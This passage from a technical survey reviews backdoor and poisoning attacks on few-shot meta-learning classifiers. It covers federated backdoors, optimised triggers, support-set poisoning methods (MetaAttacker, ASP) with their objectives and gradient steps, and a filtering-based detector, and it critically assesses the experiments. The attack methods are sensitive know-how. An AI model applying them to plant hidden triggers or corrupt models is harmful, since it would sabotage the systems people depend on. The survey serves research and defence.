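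The attacker's single update also reflects far more training than a clean user's. On mini-ImageNet, a clean user ran 100 episodes per round, while the attacker ran 150,000 before sending its update. The figures were 1,000 and 50,000 on Omniglot, and 500 and 100,000 on CelebA. The researchers use "one-shot attack" to mean that the attacker takes part in one round, regardless of the number of images.

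### The experiments

The federation had four users, one of them the attacker. The three clean users trained the model first. The attacker then joined for exactly one round, after which the clean users continued training without the attacker.

Chen and colleagues measured the ASR on 5-way 5-shot tasks drawn from the meta-training classes, each including the target class. They adapted the shared model to clean support images, normally for 50 gradient steps, and then classified triggered images of the backdoor class. They scored the images the attacker had trained on separately from held-out images. The held-out score matters more because an attacker will usually want to submit a new picture.

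On Omniglot, the attack used one target character and four backdoor characters. On mini-ImageNet, the attack was meant to make the model classify a yawl, a type of sailing boat, as an arctic fox. On CelebA, where each class is a person, the backdoor class was one man and the trigger was a black cowboy hat that nobody else in the data wore. CelebA supplied 2,156 people for meta-training and 200 for meta-testing.

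The researchers ran each attack in three situations. In the first, clean users never had images of the backdoor class. In the second, they had correctly labelled images of it during meta-training. In the third, the victim's support set also contained the backdoor class with its correct label. The table gives the ASR in per cent, measured on the attacker's training images before the slash and on held-out images after it. There were 50 clean rounds on Omniglot and 100 on the other two datasets. The last column gives the ASR straight after the attack, with 500 adaptation steps instead of 50.

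| Dataset | Where clean users have the backdoor class | Right after the attack | After clean rounds | With 500 adaptation steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | Nowhere | 78 / 77 | 50 / 50 | above 80 |
| Omniglot | Meta-training | 92 / 83 | 50 / 50 | above 80 |
| Omniglot | Meta-training and adaptation | 90 / 75 | 40 / 40 | about 10 |
| mini-ImageNet | Nowhere | 74 / 55 | 68 / 48 | about 75 / 50 |
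| mini-ImageNet | Meta-training | 76 / 50 | 69 / 42 | about 75 / 50 |
| mini-ImageNet | Meta-training and adaptation | 65 / 32 | 55 / 25 | about 55 / 30 |
| CelebA | Nowhere | 98 / 90 | 73 / 67 | 100 / 92 |
| CelebA | Meta-training | 98 / 84 | 83 / 74 | 100 / 92 |
| CelebA | Meta-training and adaptation | 95 / 76 | 69 / 60 | about 100 / 82 |

The model must assign a yawl image to one of a task's five classes even if it belongs to none of them, so the baseline in the first two situations is about 20%. Relative to this baseline, the mini-ImageNet attack is the weakest of the three. Its held-out ASR of 55% is 35 points above chance, and its much higher score on the attacker's own images suggests that the model partly memorised them.

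Longer adaptation did not weaken the backdoor when the support set lacked the backdoor class. On CelebA, the held-out ASR was 90% after 50 steps and 92% after 500. This fits the feature-reuse account, in which clean support images do not correct the response to the trigger. The extra steps may also have reduced clean accuracy on CelebA's unseen classes, which was about 85% after 50 steps and 74% after 500.

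More support images helped a little. With 15 examples per class instead of five (75 clean photographs in total), the held-out ASR on CelebA was still 85% after 500 steps, and clean accuracy on unseen classes rose to 87%.

### How quickly clean meta-training weakens the backdoor

Clean meta-training weakened the backdoors. When clean users never had the backdoor class, held-out ASR fell from 77% to 50% on Omniglot and from 90% to 67% on CelebA. On mini-ImageNet it fell only from 55% to 48%, so that backdoor looks the most durable.

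The difference may come from the length of a round. On mini-ImageNet, each clean user ran 10,000 episodes over 100 rounds, a fifteenth of what the attacker had run alone. On Omniglot, each clean user ran 50,000 episodes over 50 rounds, as many as the attacker. The CelebA users also ran 50,000 each. Per 10,000 clean episodes, the held-out ASR dropped by about 7 points on mini-ImageNet, 5.4 on Omniglot and 4.6 on CelebA. Backdoors need not fade at a steady rate, so these figures can't be used to predict when any of the backdoors would disappear, but they are no evidence that the mini-ImageNet backdoor was unusually persistent.

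For comparison, Dai and Li (2023) report in *Chameleon* that in ordinary federated learning, backdoors from earlier attacks vanish quickly once the attacker stops. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, also describe later clean updates diluting backdoors, and they designed a combination of triggers to resist this. On road signs, 120 rounds after the attack ended, their method's success rate was more than 50% above that of an existing method.

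The comparison does not show that episodic training makes backdoors last longer. Chen and colleagues used only three clean users and an attacker who almost replaced the model, and their rounds differed in length from those in other studies. A fair test would run the same attack on the same data twice, once with episodic training and once with a fixed list of classes.

### When clean users have the backdoor class

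Including correctly labelled yawls in meta-training did not consistently protect the model. After the clean rounds, the held-out ASR with these yawls was the same as without them on Omniglot, six points lower on mini-ImageNet and seven points higher on CelebA. In a repeat of the CelebA experiment with eight users, it was 16 points higher.

Episodic training offers a plausible explanation. In an ordinary classifier, every correctly labelled yawl strengthens the link between yawls and one output, which competes with the backdoor. Dai and Li found that clean images with the original and target labels of the poisoned images strongly affect how long a backdoor lasts in such classifiers. In meta-training, yawls get a new label number in each episode, so the model learns features that separate yawls from other things but no permanent label for them. The victim's task then contains no yawl class,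 so the triggered image cannot be assigned to that class.

When the support set includes the backdoor class, the model can assign the image to that class. This was the only one of these conditions that lowered the held-out ASR on all three datasets right after the attack. On Omniglot, longer adaptation nearly removed the backdoor: the held-out ASR was still 75% after 50 steps but fell to about 10% after 500. On mini-ImageNet, the ASR after 500 steps was only about 20 points lower than when the support set lacked the backdoor class. Almost all of that benefit had already appeared after 50 steps, when the held-out ASR was 32%.

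The datasets may differ because five clean drawings define an Omniglot character almost perfectly, while five photographs define "yawl" much less well. A learner with 99% accuracy can find enough evidence in a triggered character's strokes to override the trigger, but one with 60% accuracy has weaker evidence to set against it. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it fits CelebA poorly. Clean accuracy there was high, but including the backdoor class in the support set lowered the held-out ASR by only about ten points.

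The baseline is also lower here, because an unattacked model can classify the yawl correctly. Before the attack, the model classified about 10% of triggered yawls as foxes. An ASR of 25% after 100 clean rounds is therefore well above the baseline.

The method is hard to use as a defence. Someone who sets up face recognition for five relatives would also have to enrol the impostor under the impostor's own name, but the attack is most useful to an outsider, whom the victim would leave out.

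### What the experiments establish

Chen and colleagues conclude that users cannot rely on adaptation or further meta-training to remove a backdoor. Their results support this only for tasks drawn from the meta-training classes, with clean users who had genuine images of the target throughout. They also tested adaptation to unseen classes, but measured only clean accuracy there, not attack success rate.

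The target class was thus familiar to the model, which makes this test easier for the attacker than the latent backdoor's, where the released model had no output for the target. The victim's adaptation built a classifier for a new group of five known classes, and the backdoor survived it. The test does not show whether the backdoor would survive if the target appeared only in the attacker's data, or in nobody's. Since every test task contained the target, the figures also need to be scaled by the chance that a victim's task includes it.

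The choice of classes also affects the results. Each dataset had one target class, and mini-ImageNet and CelebA each had one backdoor class. On CelebA, Chen and colleagues observed that an attack is likely to do worse when the target and backdoor classes are very different, such as a man and a woman, because the triggered face may resemble another person in the task more than it resembles the target. The held-out CelebA score comes from only 12 photographs of one man. One changed prediction moves the ASR by eight points, so small differences between the situations mean little.

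The attack's stealth also varied by dataset. Clean accuracy on unseen classes stayed above 98% on Omniglot and around 85% on CelebA, but fell from about 60% to about 50% on mini-ImageNet. The attacker had only a quarter of the training classes and trained on them for 150,000 episodes, so overfitting is one possible cause. A user who tries the model on 50 photographs might miss the drop, since the sampling error is about seven points. But users who track accuracy from round to round, or pool their results, would see it fall in a single round and could go back to the previous version.

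Repeating the CelebA attack with eight users gave the same ASR right after the attack, 98% on the attacker's images and 90% on held-out ones. After 100 clean rounds, the figures were 85% and 70%. This is some evidence that the attack does not depend on having only four users. But if the server still combined three updates per round, the extra users did not dilute the malicious user's update.

### A larger federation trained with MAML

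Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, tested backdoors in federations of 100 users, ten of them malicious, with ten users taking part in each round. Two of their ten training methods were versions of Per-FedAvg, which applies MAML's objective to federated learning. The first-order version ignores second derivatives, while the Hessian-free version approximates them. After training, each clean user adapted the shared model to their own data.

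Boosting largely failed under Hessian-free MAML. With a boost factor of 20, the attack success rate (ASR) on the image dataset Fashion-MNIST was 9.8%, compared with 9.7% without an attack. On two other image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was 8.5% and 5.6%, compared with 6.5% and 1.8% without an attack. The only clear effect was on N-BaIoT, a dataset of network traffic from household devices, where the ASR was 26.4% with the attack and 14.0% without it.

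This does not mean that MAML removed the backdoor, because the boosted attack did equally badly on Fashion-MNIST under plain federated averaging followed by fine-tuning, with an ASR of 10.6%. The attack may also have overshot, since with ten equally weighted updates, a boost factor of 20 moves the shared model twice the distance to the attacker's own weights.

The Sybil attack is simpler and gives a better comparison between the training methods. Malicious users poison their own data and send their updates without boosting, round after round. The first three columns of results show the attack's ASR in per cent under plain averaging and the two versions of MAML. The last column shows results for an attack with an optimised trigger.

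| Dataset | Sybil, plain averaging | Sybil, first-order MAML | Sybil, Hessian-free MAML | Optimised trigger, Hessian-free MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.6 | 33.2 | 14.9 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7 | 89.5 | 51.1 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.0 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 99.8 |
| N-BaIoT | 92.7 | 75.7 | 53.3 | 82.7 |

Training for fast adaptation with MAML had no consistent effect on whether a simple backdoor survived. It lowered the Sybil attack's success on two datasets and raised it on the other two.

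The optimised trigger is the contribution of Lyu and colleagues. Ordinary attackers pick a pattern and train the model to respond to it. In this attack, called PFedBA, the attacker also adjusts the pattern Δ to suit the model. Write L for the classification loss, x+Δ for image x with the pattern pasted in, y for its true class and t for the target class. The attacker searches for the Δ that minimises

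Σ ‖∇L(x+Δ, t) − ∇L(x, y)‖

summed over the attacker's images. The first gradient is the change in weights that would strengthen the backdoor, and the second is the change that would improve clean accuracy. If the two are close, a victim who adapts to clean data also reinforces the backdoor. In the first round of the attack, the attacker starts with a pattern that the clean model already tends to assign to the target class, so the weights need less alteration.

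With this trigger, the ASR under Hessian-free MAML exceeded 82% on every dataset, and clean accuracy stayed within two points of the unattacked model's. The method addresses the weakness of a fixed trigger, which clean data neither strengthens nor directly opposes.

All 100 users in these experiments had the same classes, and each numbered output always stood for the same class. Users differed in how many examples they had of each class. Each user adapted on several hundred images on average, instead of 25. The results apply to MAML's objective without the random class order of episodic training, and they cannot show whether an optimised trigger would carry over to new classes.

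*BAPFL* (2025) comes closer to a prototypical network because it attacks a federated system whose users exchange class prototypes. Malicious users upload poisoned prototypes so that clean users' models assign triggered inputs to the target class. *BAPFL* assumes that the attacker can know which classes the clean users have. This avoids the target-presence problem, but it also means the attack is aimed at classes the attacker can name.

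### Poisoning centralised meta-training

A few-shot model is usually trained by a single organisation on one pool of data. An attacker who can only add images to that pool is much weaker than the malicious user in a federation, who also decides how to combine the images into episodes.

Episode sampling is the main obstacle for an attacker who poisons only the pool of training images. Chen and colleagues' attacker put the target in all 150,000 mini-ImageNet episodes. If the attacker instead hides yawl pictures containing the trigger among the fox pictures in a pool of 64 classes, the fox class appears in 7.8% of episodes, or about 3,100 in a training run of 40,000. With 1,200 Omniglot characters, the target appears in only about 170 episodes in a run of the same length. The attacker also cannot choose the target's output number or boost the result of training. But the poison arrives through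 ordinary training data, so a server that screens users' updates would not detect it.

The only study close to this setting, *Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), used MAML-style training to plant several backdoors in models that recognise spoken keywords. To create the trigger, a program replaces some of the speaker's sounds in a short part of the recording with similar ones in another person's voice. Each substitute voice has its own target keyword.

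The training treats clean classification as one task and each backdoor as another, and divides the data for each into a support set and a query set. The tasks can pull the weights in opposite directions. Write g for the gradient of the clean task and b for that of a backdoor task. Whenever b·g is negative, so that the backdoor step would harm clean accuracy, the attacker replaces b with

b − (b·g / ‖g‖²) g

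This removes the part of the backdoor step that works against the clean task and keeps the rest. The attacker then adds the average of the adjusted backdoor gradients to g and updates the model.

With three backdoors, the ASR was between 98.2% and 99.7% on four kinds of network. The attackers then trained the model further to add a fourth voice as a trigger, which took 250 to 280 poisoned recordings and gave an ASR of 97.1% to 98.5%. Planting one such backdoor in a clean model took 350 to 450 poisoned recordings and gave an ASR of 97.5% to 99.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller number of recordings to meta-learning, through which they believe the model learns how to acquire backdoors. But the model already contained three similar backdoors, planted with at least 900 poisoned recordings, and these could explain some of the difference.

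This attack has quite limited relevance to few-shot classification. The attacker runs the entire training procedure instead of poisoning someone else's. The ten keywords stay the same, and new tasks introduce new triggers rather than new classes. The attacker also uses adaptation to add backdoors, whereas a few-shot user needs to know whether a backdoor survives adaptation to clean examples.

No study published by December 2026 appears to have poisoned the data for centralised episodic training and measured the attack success rate on target classes absent from the clean training pool. This may be partly because researchers consider the scenario unrealistic. Liu and colleagues rule it out from the outset. They also set aside the 2020 attack because it was designed for federated learning and, in their words, "does not consider the assumptions of few-shot tasks".

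The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. A test of the weaker claim about new classes would include the target class in meta-training only through the attacker's images, then present it to the victim as a new class with clean support examples. A test of the stronger claim would leave the target class out of meta-training altogether. Both tests should vary the target's output number between tasks and use an unpoisoned model as the baseline. Running them on a prototypical network as well as on MAML or Reptile would show how much of the backdoor is in the features, since a prototypical network has no trained head that could contain it.

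## 2020 to 2022: poisoning the examples a meta-learner adapts to

Chen and colleagues' attack poisoned the shared model and left the victim's support images clean. An attacker can instead poison the support set given to a clean meta-learner. Xu and colleagues introduced the first such attack, MetaAttacker, in 2020. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2021) followed with a related method in *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*. Both attacks make the adapted classifier inaccurate on unmodified images, without using a trigger.

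### Lower accuracy instead of a hidden trigger

The difference from a backdoor shows in what the attacker optimises. Suppose the victim adapts to an altered support set, and L is the loss of the resulting classifier. The two kinds of attacker choose their alterations as follows:

- accuracy attack: maximise L(clean queries, true classes)
- backdoor attack: minimise L(clean queries, true classes) + L(triggered queries, target class)

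Both lines of attack use the loss on clean queries, but accuracy attackers try to raise it while backdoor attackers try to lower it. An accuracy attacker doesn't need to alter any query images, but any victim who tests the classifier on a few trusted photographs can see the damage.

Accuracy attacks still matter for backdoors because both kinds of attacker must work out how changing a support image will change the adapted classifier. Liu and colleagues, among others, later attacked support sets with triggers.

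An attacker can predict the effect of a poisoned example much more easily in few-shot learning than in ordinary training. An ordinary network goes through thousands of updates on a large dataset, so the effect of one image is small and hard to trace. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on an ordinary image classifier that altered one training image and changed the prediction for one chosen test image in 57% of attempts. A few-shot learner adapts in a handful of gradient steps, or by averaging a few vectors, so an attacker with a copy of the model can simulate the adaptation exactly.

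The choice of support images strongly affects accuracy even without tampering. *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data* (2021) reports that one-shot accuracy can range from well below chance to above 90%, depending on which unaltered photographs are used. Someone who supplies the examples could therefore lower accuracy just by choosing bad ones.

### How MetaAttacker alters an image

MetaAttacker is a white-box attack, so the attacker knows the model's weights and its adaptation procedure. The attacker also has the clean support set, but not the query images on which the victim will use the classifier. As a substitute, the attacker measures the damage on the original support images. The objective is to find an altered support set S′ that maximises

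Σ L(x, y; φ(S′))

Here φ(S′) is the weights after adaptation to S′, and the sum runs over the clean support images x with their labels y. The assumption is that a classifier that misclassifies the clean versions of its own training images will also misclassify new images.

The attacker may change at most k images, and each pixel by at most ε. All labels stay correct, which makes this a clean-label attack. For a given choice of images, the attacker repeats four steps 100 times.

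1. Adapt the model to the current version of S′.
2. Compute the adapted model's loss on the clean support images.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel of the chosen images.
4. Move each pixel a small distance in the direction that raises the loss, and cut back any change larger than ε.

The gradient in the third step has to pass through the adaptation itself. MAML's inner step moves the starting weights θ by −α times the sum of the support images' gradients. With one such step, changing image xᵢ changes only its own term in the sum, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to xᵢ is

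−α · [∂/∂xᵢ ∇L(xᵢ; θ)]ᵀ · g

where g is the gradient of the clean loss at the adapted weights φ. The attacker is therefore adjusting the picture until its contribution to the weight update works against the contributions that clean images would make. Meta-training favours weights for which a step on some examples also helps on the rest, as Nichol and colleagues found, and MetaAttacker creates examples on which a step hurts the rest.

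When MAML adapts over several steps, it uses each image in every step, so the attacker adds up the image's effects through all of them, which requires higher-order derivatives. Xu and colleagues argue that this extra computation is necessary because a first-order attack has little influence on the model once MAML takes more steps. Prototypical networks adapt by simply averaging features, so an ordinary gradient is enough to attack them.

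The attacker also has to decide which images to alter. In a 5-way 5-shot task, there are about 3.3 million ways to choose 10 of the 25 images. MetaAttacker chooses greedily. It tries each image alone, keeps the one that does the most damage, then tries each remaining image in combination with it, and so on. Choosing 10 images this way takes 205 trials. The greedy choice may miss the best combination, so an attacker with the same powers might do more damage than the results show.

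### Results on MAML

Xu and colleagues attacked a four-layer network trained with MAML on 100 test tasks, each with 75 query images. The table gives percentage accuracy after one, five and ten adaptation steps. Adding random noise of the same maximum size to ten images and adapting from random weights, without meta-training, serve as comparisons.

| Support images altered | mini-ImageNet, 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | Omniglot, 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
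|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.5 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| 1 of 25 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 56.6 | 96.2 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| 2 of 25 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 51.2 | 93.3 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| 5 of 25 | 25.6 | 33.0 | 40.6 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 10 of 25 | 16.2 | 20.4 | 22.8 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 62.4 |
| Random noise on 10 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 65.4 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| None, random starting weights | 23.4 | 23.4 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 52.6 | 54.4 |

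On mini-ImageNet, altering a single photograph lowers accuracy by 9 to 15 points. With ten altered photographs, the meta-trained model performs worse than a network that starts from random weights, and with one adaptation step its accuracy is 16.2%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Random noise lowers accuracy by about a point, so the damage comes from the direction of the changes rather than a general loss of image quality.

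The mini-ImageNet figures exclude tasks on which the clean model scored below 55%, since there is little point in attacking a classifier that has already failed. This filter raised clean accuracy after one step from 58.8% to 63.3%, a small difference compared with the 47-point drop.

Omniglot is harder to attack than the table suggests, because the attacker was allowed much larger changes to the images. The limit ε was 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the 8/255 (about 0.03) allowed on mini-ImageNet, yet accuracy stayed above 60%. Xu and colleagues call both limits unnoticeable. That is plausible for a 3% change in a photograph, but a 30% change on the blank background of a handwritten character would probably show as grey speckles.

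More adaptation steps made MAML more robust on mini-ImageNet. With five altered images, accuracy was 25.6% after one step and 40.6% after ten. On Omniglot, most of the improvement came between one and five steps, and ten steps were no better than five. The attacker knew how many steps the victim would take, so the results don't show how well the attack works when the victim takes more steps than the attacker expected.

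### Harming one class by altering another

Xu and colleagues also tested attacks meant to make the classifier fail on a single class. In a direct attack, the attacker alters support images of that class. In what they call an influence attack, the attacker may alter images of only one other class, for example changing pictures of dogs so that the model stops recognising cats.

Altering all five images of the attacked class reduced MAML's accuracy on that class to around 10%. Altering images of a different class also reduced that accuracy, most clearly when MAML took only one adaptation step. With five or ten steps, altering the attacked class's own images was usually more effective.

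SNAIL, which reads the labelled support images and the query as one sequence and predicts the query's label, was vulnerable to both direct and influence attacks on Omniglot. Direct attacks also did great damage to prototypical networks, but influence attacks had almost no effect on them.

The paper does not explain this difference, but a likely reason is that each prototype is the mean of one class only, so altering dog pictures moves the dog prototype and leaves the cat prototype where it was. Suppose a typical cat query lies at distance r from the cat prototype and at a larger distance D from the nearest other prototype. To get the query misclassified by altering dogs, the attacker has to bring the dog prototype within r of it. On Omniglot, where the network is about 99% accurate, r should be small compared with D, so the dog prototype must move most of the way to the query and land in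 a small region around it. Altering the cat pictures is easier because the attacker only has to move the cat prototype more than D away from the query, which is possible in many directions.

MAML and SNAIL have no such separation. In MAML, all 25 images contribute to one update of shared weights, and a dog picture also lowers the scores of the other four outputs, so an altered dog picture can change both the features and the output weights used to classify cats. SNAIL's attention layers mix information from the entire support set.

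This protection is narrow. An attacker who can choose any image will alter the cats instead, and attacks on overall accuracy also succeeded against prototypical networks. The protection also requires a fixed feature extractor. If the extractor adjusts to the support set, altered dogs can change the features of cats.

### Adversarial support poisoning and the swap baseline

Oldewage and colleagues mainly attack Simple CNAPS, an amortised meta-learner with an adjustable extractor of this kind. An additional network takes the support set as input and produces the settings for the new task in a single pass, without gradient steps. These settings rescale and shift the features inside the extractor, so a layer's output z becomes ζz + β, where ζ and β depend on the support set. The classifier then compares each query with class means, much like a prototypical network. *Advances in Meta-Learning,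 Robustness, and Second-Order Optimisation in Deep Learning* points out that poison is especially easy to compute for such learners because the whole process is one differentiable calculation.

Adversarial support poisoning (ASP) resembles MetaAttacker, but the attacker estimates the damage on an extra set of labelled images, called the seed query set. Write x and y for the support images and their labels, x\* and y\* for the seed images and theirs, and g for the adaptation procedure. The attacker looks for changes δ that maximise

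L(f(x\*, g(x + δ, y)), y\*), with no pixel changed by more than ε

The attacker optimises all the altered images together, so one can reinforce another. Oldewage and colleagues call the result a colluding set. They compared it with a simpler method, the swap attack. In a swap attack, the attacker adapts the model to clean support images, then runs an ordinary evasion attack, perturbing query images until the adapted model misclassifies them. The attacker then places the perturbed images, with their correct labels, in the support set. The swap attack needs much less computation because it doesn't calculate how its images will affect adaptation.

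The experiments used Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets whose tasks vary in size and have up to 500 support images. The attacker altered 20% of the support images in every class, changing them by up to 5% of the brightness range. The researchers then tested the classifier on new query images. The table shows accuracy in per cent on six of the datasets. The last column gives the relative loss, which is the drop as a share of clean accuracy.

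| Dataset | Clean | ASP, seed images | ASP, new images | Swap, new images | Relative loss, ASP / swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2 | 1.5 | 14.8 | 42.8 | 71.7 / 18.0 |
| Aircraft | 78.5 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 65.3 | 90.8 / 16.8 |
| Birds | 71.4 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 50.6 | 87.5 / 29.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 25.0 | 85.6 / 53.3 |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 41.3 | 57.7 | 44.2 / 22.1 |
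| MNIST (digits) | 90.3 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 85.8 | 23.7 / 5.0 |

An attacker who knows the model can do much more damage by optimising through the adaptation step. On ImageNet tasks, ASP removed 37 points of accuracy, compared with 9 for the swap attack. ASP also carried over well from the seed images to new ones, although it lost some of its strength.

The attack was least effective on the sketches and digits, and MetaAttacker had also worked poorly on Omniglot's characters. It may be harder to mislead a feature extractor with small changes to simple line drawings, but neither study tested this. Oldewage and colleagues give no ASP result for Omniglot on new query images because its test classes have too few pictures. On the seed images, Omniglot accuracy fell to about zero. They report similar outcomes for attacks on MAML, prototypical networks and the original CNAPS.

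### Why the advantage disappears on another network

An attacker who doesn't have the victim's model has to prepare the images on a substitute and hope they also work on the victim's. Evasion attacks often transfer between networks this way, and Oldewage and colleagues expected ASP to transfer too, since the substitute and the victim's model would use the same learning method.

They prepared the images on one version of Simple CNAPS and tested them on two others that lacked its task-specific rescaling. One had the same feature extractor, and the other had an extractor of the same design from a separate training run. These tests used CIFAR-100 and a much more powerful attacker, who could change each pixel by 30% of the brightness range in half or all of the support images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

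| Victim | Share of images altered | Clean | ASP | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network | All | 54.2 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Same network | Half | 54.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Rescaling switched off | All | 50.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Rescaling switched off | Half | 50.5 | 32.7 | 28.2 |
| Different extractor | All | 39.1 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| Different extractor | Half | 40.1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |

Attacks on the whole support set transferred well, but an attacker with that much control has little need for a sophisticated method. When half of the images stayed clean, both attacks lost most of their effect, and ASP was no better than the swap attack. The ranking of the two attacks reversed more clearly in a test on ImageNet tasks, with changes of up to 10%. On the network used to prepare the images, ASP cut accuracy from 54.1% to 16.0%, while the swap attack cut it only to 50.9%. On a separately trained extractor with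 a clean accuracy of 45.7%, ASP cut accuracy to 41.8% and the swap attack cut it to 35.7%. The paper does not explain why the swap images did more harm to a network the attacker had not seen than to the one used to make them.

Oldewage and colleagues considered two explanations for the failure. The two networks may draw different boundaries between classes, or the attack may fit too closely to one network and one support set. They tested four remedies.

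- **Relabelling.** They gave the substitute model the labels that the victim model would assign to the support images, so that both models had similar class boundaries. This helped both attacks. On the different extractor, accuracy fell from 43.9% to 19.2% with ASP and to 21.4% with the swap attack. It requires access to the victim's predictions.
- **A different starting point.** They spent half of the computation on an evasion attack and used the result to start ASP. On ImageNet tasks, this transferred no better than ordinary ASP and sometimes worse.
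- **Changing the clean images.** They varied the clean part of the support set during the optimisation, so that the poison would depend less on it. With half of the set altered, ASP left 30.0% accuracy, about the same as before. With 20% altered, it reduced accuracy only from 55.1% to 51.7%, and the swap attack did better at 48.4%.
- **Dropout.** They randomly disabled parts of the rescaling during the optimisation, a standard method against overfitting. The most successful version left 26.5% accuracy with ASP and 30.5% with the swap attack.

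They conclude that ASP never transferred significantly better than the baseline. But in the relabelling and dropout tests, ASP did better and the reported 95% intervals for the two attacks just fail to overlap. ASP may therefore have a small advantage when transferred, though far smaller than in the white-box tests.

Oldewage and colleagues regard poor transfer as an obstacle to using ASP in practice. How much it hinders an attacker depends on where the victim gets the model. A company with a private model is fairly well protected. Someone who downloads a published feature extractor from an official source avoids poisoned meta-training, but an attacker can download the same extractor and tailor poisoned images to it.

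The 2022 paper by Oldewage and colleagues covers only attacks that lower accuracy, but an earlier version seems to have included a backdoor. Kato, Takahashi and Suzuki (2023), in *Backdoor poisoning attacks against few-shot classifiers based on meta-learning*, write that Oldewage and colleagues had "only briefly explored" backdoor poisoning at meta-testing, under limited conditions. The 2021 workshop version also proposed training the meta-learner on adversarial examples as a defence. This training significantly improved its robustness to both poisoning and evasion.

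### Detecting a poisoned support set

Retraining a meta-learner takes a lot of compute, and a user who downloads one may be unable to do it. In *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*, Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020) instead proposed checking the support images before using them.

They assumed a white-box attacker who replaces all the support images of one class so that the model no longer recognises that class. The attacker doesn't know which other classes will be in the victim's task, so at each optimisation step the attacker samples a new episode, with new companion classes and new support and query images, and adjusts the poison to work with it.

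The poisoned images remained harmful in new tasks with different companion classes and query images. A poisoned set of wolf pictures could therefore harm any later task that reuses it. Adding the same pixel changes to new pictures of the class worked less well, so the poison depended partly on the original pictures.

The attack defeats an obvious check, which is to set aside one support image and see whether the model can classify it from the others. A follow-up paper, *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021), applied this check to prototypical networks on mini-ImageNet. The model classified the held-out image correctly 67.9% of the time with clean images and 99.9% with poisoned ones. The attack had given the poisoned images similar features, far from those of genuine images of the class, so a victim who tested the classifier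 only on the supplied images would conclude that it was unusually good.

The detector makes use of the fact that this similarity is fragile. For a class with n support images, it works in four steps.

1. Set aside one image q at random and keep the other n − 1 as a small support set A.
2. Pass the images in A through a filter r that removes fine detail but leaves clean images largely unchanged.
3. Compute the model's class scores h for q twice, once with A and once with the filtered version r(A).
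4. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores:

U = ‖h(r(A), q) − h(A, q)‖₁

If the images are clean, filtering should change little. If they are poisoned, filtering removes part of the perturbation from A but not from q, so A and q no longer match and U rises. The user flags the class when U exceeds a threshold chosen on clean images, for instance one that wrongly flags 5% of them.

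The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained only to reproduce pixels did poorly, so Tan and colleagues trained it further to make the few-shot model's features for the reconstructed image also match those for the original. This training needs no poisoned examples. They compared the autoencoder with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a two-by-two neighbourhood and needs no training.

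The table gives the results as AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned set gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, not a detection rate. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The autoencoder's value is before the slash and the median filter's is after it. The PGD attack takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed pixel limit, here 12/255, while CW-SGD has no fixed limit but penalises large changes. CUB is a collection of bird photographs.

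| Model (5-way 5-shot) | mini-ImageNet, PGD | mini-ImageNet, CW-SGD | CUB, PGD | CUB, CW-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation network | 0.999 / 0.998 | 0.979 / 0.936 | 0.997 / 0.983 | 0.974 / 0.899 |
| Cross-attention network | 0.999 / 0.995 | 0.999 / 0.963 | 0.999 / 0.985 | 0.988 / 0.986 |
| Prototypical network | 0.999 / 0.998 | 0.973 / 0.945 | 0.999 / 0.997 | 0.942 / 0.929 |

The 2020 paper covered the relation network and the cross-attention network. Both compare query features with support features, as a prototypical network does, but they learn part of the comparison. The follow-up added prototypical networks, for which the autoencoder had its lowest score. In the follow-up, the autoencoder also did well against weaker attacks, which could change each pixel by at most 6/255 or 3/255.

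When Tan and colleagues checked only whether filtering changed the predicted class, instead of using the full class scores, the AUROC for the relation network on mini-ImageNet under PGD fell from 0.999 to 0.451, which is no better than chance. Other filters were also less reliable. Random noise reached an AUROC of 0.998 for prototypical networks in the same test but 0.007 for the cross-attention network under CW-SGD.

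A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If its threshold wrongly flags 5% of clean classes and the errors are independent, a user who checks all five classes of a clean task would get at least one false alarm in about 23% of tasks. That may be acceptable when a person can recheck 25 images, but less so in an automated system.

The method also needs several images per class, because setting aside the only image in a 1-shot task leaves nothing to compare it with. Even with five images, the detector works best when the attacker has altered all of them. When Tan and colleagues tested the cross-attention network with one poisoned image out of five, the AUROC fell. The detector may set aside the poisoned image and leave it unfiltered. They suggest averaging the score over several splits, and note that an attack with one image also does less damage. But their attacker poisoned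 only one class. ASP at 20% alters one image in five in every class, the pattern that is harder to detect, and it still removed most of the accuracy on ImageNet tasks. Neither paper tested the detector against ASP or MetaAttacker.

The attackers in these tests also did not try to evade the detector. A white-box attacker who knew about the filter could add the score U to the objective and look for harmful images that keep U low. The detector may also miss backdoors, since a filter designed to remove faint perturbations may leave a visible trigger patch intact, and the features would then stay the same before and after filtering. Certified defences, which came later, do not rely on such signs and instead give a proven limit on how many support images can be altered without changing a prediction.

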